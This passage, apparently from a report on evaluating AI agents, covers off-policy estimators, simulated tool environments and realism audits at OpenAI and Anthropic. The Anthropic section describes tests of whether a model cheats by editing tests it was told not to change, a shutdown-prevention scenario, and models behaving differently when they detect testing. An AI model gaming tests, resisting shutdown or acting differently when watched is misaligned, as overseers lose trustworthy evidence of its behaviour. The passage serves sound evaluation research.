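For runs with several steps, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. At step t, the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ. The ratio for that step is

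ρₜ = probability that the new agent takes aₜ in sₜ ÷ probability that the old agent takes aₜ in sₜ

and the estimate over n logged runs of H steps is

estimated success rate = (1/n) × sum over runs of (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H × outcome)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weights are the same ones an evaluator uses to correct for a deliberately altered agent when measuring rare failures, except that here the evaluator didn't choose the old agent.

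The estimate is unbiased under four conditions. The old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. The probabilities must be correct, which means the recorded state must include everything that influenced the old agent's choice. The environment must respond as it did when the logs were made. The new agent must have been designed and selected without using the same logs, since an agent tuned to those runs would get too high a score.

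Even when all four hold, long runs cause trouble. Suppose the new agent always makes one particular choice at each step, and the old agent made the same choice 80% of the time. The share of logged runs that agree all the way through 20 steps is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%

Importance sampling estimates a new agent's average score from logged runs. It weights each run by the probability that the new agent would take the same actions, divided by the probability that the logged agent would. Suppose the new agent always takes the same action in a given situation, and the logged agent chooses that action 80% of the time. After 20 steps, about 115 of 10,000 logged runs still match the new agent's choices. Each of these gets a weight of 87, and the rest get zero. With 200 logged runs, only two or three would match. After 50 steps, about one run in 70,000 would match. Jiang and Li say that the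 variance of the estimate easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

One common remedy is to divide by the average weight, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Another is to weight each reward only by the choices made before it. This helps if the agent earns rewards throughout the run, but not if the evaluator scores only the final booking.

The problem is worse for a language model, because it chooses from all possible texts instead of a short list. *The Replay Gap* points out that the old model gives almost no probability to most of what the new one might write. According to *OTROPE* (2026), the ratios for long outputs are hard to estimate and very unstable. Grouping texts by what they do would bring the two agents' probabilities closer together, but the evaluator would then need the probability of each group, and hidden reasoning makes that very hard to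 calculate.

The old agent's probabilities may also be missing, for instance if the logs come from several versions of a hosted agent. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model on the logs to generate new runs and steers them towards what the new agent would do. At full steering strength, the generated runs follow the new agent's distribution if the trained model reproduces the distribution in the logs exactly. In practice the evaluator has to choose the strength, because stronger steering makes the runs more like the new agent's but the responses less realistic.

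### Combining weights with predictions

Jiang and Li reduce the variance by adding a second source of information. From separate data, the evaluator first builds a program that predicts the outcome of each choice. The weights then have to correct only the prediction's errors. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate from one logged case is

predicted outcome for the new agent + ρ × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the logged action)

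In the example with quiet and busy days, suppose the program predicts that sorting succeeds 80% of the time on quiet days and 40% on busy ones. Its average of 60% is 10 points too low. On the 40 matching quiet runs, it predicts 32 successes but there were 36. On the 10 matching busy runs, it predicts 4 but there were 5. The correction is

(4 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) / 100 = 10 percentage points

which brings the estimate to the correct 70%. For longer runs, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, replacing the actual outcome at each step with any reward received there plus the corrected estimate for the rest of the run.

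If the weights are correct and the evaluator made the predictions from separate data, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are. If the evaluator also has to estimate the old agent's probabilities, the estimate in the single-decision case still approaches the truth as the data grow, as long as either the probabilities or the predictions are correct, so statisticians call the method doubly robust. There is no such guarantee if both are wrong.

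In most of Jiang and Li's experiments, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than weighting alone. One experiment used 100-step runs of a simulated car trying to climb a hill, but the car had only three possible actions, and the logs came from choosing among them at random.

Good predictions can't remove all the variance. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit for environments in which the state is the whole history, as it is for an agent that rereads its transcript. The variance of any unbiased estimate then includes the variance from the environment's random responses, multiplied by the squared weights. In the 20-step example with 80% agreement, randomness in the final response adds about 87 times as much variance per run as it would if the new agent ran directly. If the environment always responds identically, it adds no variance, but the evaluator would still need perfect predictions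 to reach the lower limit, and would then have no need for the logs.

### Live trials for the missing actions

If the old agents never opened the cancellation page, a million more runs by the same agents won't show what happens there. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, therefore combine existing logs with a small number of live trials aimed at the gaps. Their method, CAD, chooses trials that reduce this measure:

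mismatch = sum over states and actions of (new agent's share)² ÷ (share in the data)

Here "share" means the fraction of its time an agent spends on a particular action in a particular state. Suppose the new agent spends 90% of its steps on search pages and 10% on the calendar, but the 900 logged runs spend 0.1% of theirs on the calendar. The mismatch is 0.81 / 0.999 + 0.01 / 0.001, or about 10.8. Adding 100 live trials that spend half their steps on the calendar reduces the mismatch to about 1.05. The worst-case squared error is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs, so the error falls by a factor of about eleven.

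The trials have to start where ordinary runs do and reach the calendar through the site, so CAD considers only patterns of visits that the environment allows. It also updates its plan as results arrive. It improved estimates in a grid world, a simulated moon landing and a driving task based on recorded traffic. In all three, the agent has few actions to choose from and the new agent's probability of taking each one is known, so the method would need adapting for a language model.

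An evaluator can apply the same idea to the 30 departures without any weights. If the live site still offers the same rooms and rates, the evaluator picks 10 of the 30 at random, repeats the recorded actions on the live site and lets the agent continue. If 4 of the 10 succeed, the best estimate is that 12 of the 30 would have succeeded, for an overall rate of 66%. The 10 must be chosen at random because the departures that are easiest to reproduce may also be the easiest to complete.

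### Letting a model invent the response

When nobody can run the missing action, a language model can write the response. Given the recorded pages and the agent's request, it might produce a cancellation page consistent with both. If the model is used only after departures, the bounds still apply. If 20 of the 30 simulated endings are successes, the evaluator can report a 70% success rate, and should add that 60 points come from the recording and 10 from the simulation.

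A model can write a plausible response more easily than it can keep track of what the action changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the complete state before a call, and the call itself, then asked them to write the tool's reply and list the changes to the state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when nothing was supposed to change, but only 10 to 23% of the time when something was. For four of the models, the reply was fully correct in 50 to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong on larger updates.

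A simulated hotel site might therefore answer "Your booking is cancelled" but leave the booking in the account. The agent couldn't notice until it checked the account again, and a grader that checks the final state would count a failure that the agent didn't cause. The test was strict, since one wrong timestamp made the whole state wrong, and the models weren't using extended reasoning. But the models had the tool's code, which an evaluator won't have for someone else's website.

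Errors like these can make a simulation look accurate when it isn't. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) had an agent do tasks in two text-based worlds, ALFWorld and SciWorld, and in simulations of them. It then repeated the actions from the simulated runs in the real environment:

| World and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when repeating the simulated run's actions for real |
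|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |

The prompted model allowed actions that the real ALFWorld environment rejects, then stayed consistent with its own mistakes. An evaluator who compared only the first two columns would therefore mistake it for a good simulator. Trace2Env, the paper's proposed system, infers the environment's rules from recorded runs and tracks its state. It rejected more of the agent's actions, which made its success rate lower but more accurate.

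Departures are especially hard to simulate because the recording contains no example of the agent's action. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that language models mispredicted the effects of actions absent from the log, and that their errors accumulated over time. Real observations can help, as *From Word to World* (2025) found with a simulation of web search. The simulation drifted from the real environment, but when it started from real search results, its consistency with that environment rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A run that follows a recording until the agent departs also gives the simulator real observations to start from, which is a similar advantage for at least the first few steps.

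Another remedy is to have the simulator run code wherever possible. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones, starting both from the same state. When a language model without special preparation simulated the tools, it often rejected valid requests because of rules it had made up, and returned generic error messages. Tools simulated in code behaved much more like the real ones.

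### OpenAI's simulated tools for coding agents

Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts for ChatGPT stopped after one reply, also tried to forecast how a new model would behave as a coding agent, where one turn can involve hundreds of tool calls. It is often impossible to rebuild every outside system those calls depend on, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

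They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the company's own employees. They kept the start of each run and had GPT-5.5 continue in place of GPT-5.4, with another copy of GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- The original run. If the new model makes a call that the old one made, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any failure of the network or a service.
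- The code as it was at the time, in a container. The simulator can run commands that don't need outside systems and return the real output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Each aid improved realism by itself.

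This is a large improvement, especially because the two endings came from different models, whose writing styles could have given the judge another clue. But the researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this judge, while making the judge stricter in turn. A different judge might detect something this one missed.

Williams and colleagues also checked the simulation against real behavior. When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often in each category as in the real internal data. This is better evidence for the failure rates than the judge's guesses, but it tests the easiest case, because a model continuing its own run is more likely to repeat calls whose results were recorded. They note that the original run becomes less useful when a new model takes a very different path.

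### Realistic coding audits at Anthropic

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied a similar problem in Petri, whose auditor normally invents the whole environment. They gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They then examined whether the model would cheat when it had to fix a bug, one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the auditor had told it not to change the tests.

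A judge compared each of 50 audits with 25 real transcripts of coding work by one of the researchers, and tried to pick out the audit in each pair. The judge mistook the audit for real work in 4.6% of pairs without the library and 32.8% with it. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because here the real and simulated transcripts were about different tasks.

The task itself can reveal that a situation is a test. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the audit's success rate with the judge stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that contained harmful requests, so a low score can mean that the situation is unusual, even if the environment is accurate.

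Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. But with only 50 audits in each group, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points if the model cheated around half the time. Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary and add that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

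### Why looking real is not enough

A judge that compares one real transcript with one simulated transcript can't see how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the real hotel site refuses 10% of cancellations, and after 40% of those refusals the agent wrongly tells the customer that a refund is coming. The agent's failure rate on the real site is then 4% of cancellations. A simulator that always confirms the cancellation produces no such failures, yet each of its transcripts looks normal, because 90% of real ones also contain a confirmation. Even a judge that recognizes every refusal as real has to guess in the other 90% of pairs, so it mistakes the simulation for the real site 45% of the time.

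Counting events across many runs would expose this simulator, because 200 real cancellations should produce about 20 refusals and the simulated ones produce none. An evaluator should compare the rates of refusals, error messages and delays before looking at the agent's behavior. OpenAI's simulator copies failures from the original run partly because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

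Some failures are invisible to both the simulator and the grader. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control smart homes. All 240 trials with lights passed in an advanced simulator, but a camera in the real rooms recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Checking the lights' final state would also have missed them. A comparison with live runs can therefore reveal only failures that the instruments observing those runs can detect.

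A simulation can help an evaluator choose between agents without showing how often each would fail in reality. In *C-World* (2026), agents ranked much the same with simulated tools as with real ones, with a correlation of 0.883. But three agents that fail 2, 4 and 8% of the time in a simulation could fail 10, 20 and 40% of the time in reality and still rank in the same order.

### Using paired live runs to correct a simulation

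As with a copied website, the evaluator can check a simulated failure rate by running some of the same tasks live, and can then use the results to correct it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method for robots, called SureSim, that also makes sense for agents. It combines many simulated runs with a small number of pairs, each consisting of one real and one simulated run of the same task:

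estimated real rate = rate in the many simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the hotel agent books the wrong room in 6% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 200 pairs of runs, each with one on the live site and one in the simulation, it books the wrong room in 20 live runs (10%) and 11 simulated runs (5.5%). Adding the 4.5-point difference to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10.5%. The pairs must be a random sample of the tasks and include runs in which the agent departs from the recording, because only those runs depend on the simulator.

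How much the simulated runs add depends on whether the agent fails the same tasks in simulation as on the live site. If 7 of the 11 simulated failures are paired with a live failure, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.1 percentage points, the same as from the 200 live runs alone, so the 2,000 simulated runs add nothing. If 10 of the 11 match, it falls to 1.7 points, which would otherwise take about 100 more live runs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that in one of SureSim's own tests, the simulation predicted real outcomes poorly and adding simulated runs made the estimate no more precise. Running the pairs first is best, since they show whether thousands of simulated runs would be worth doing.
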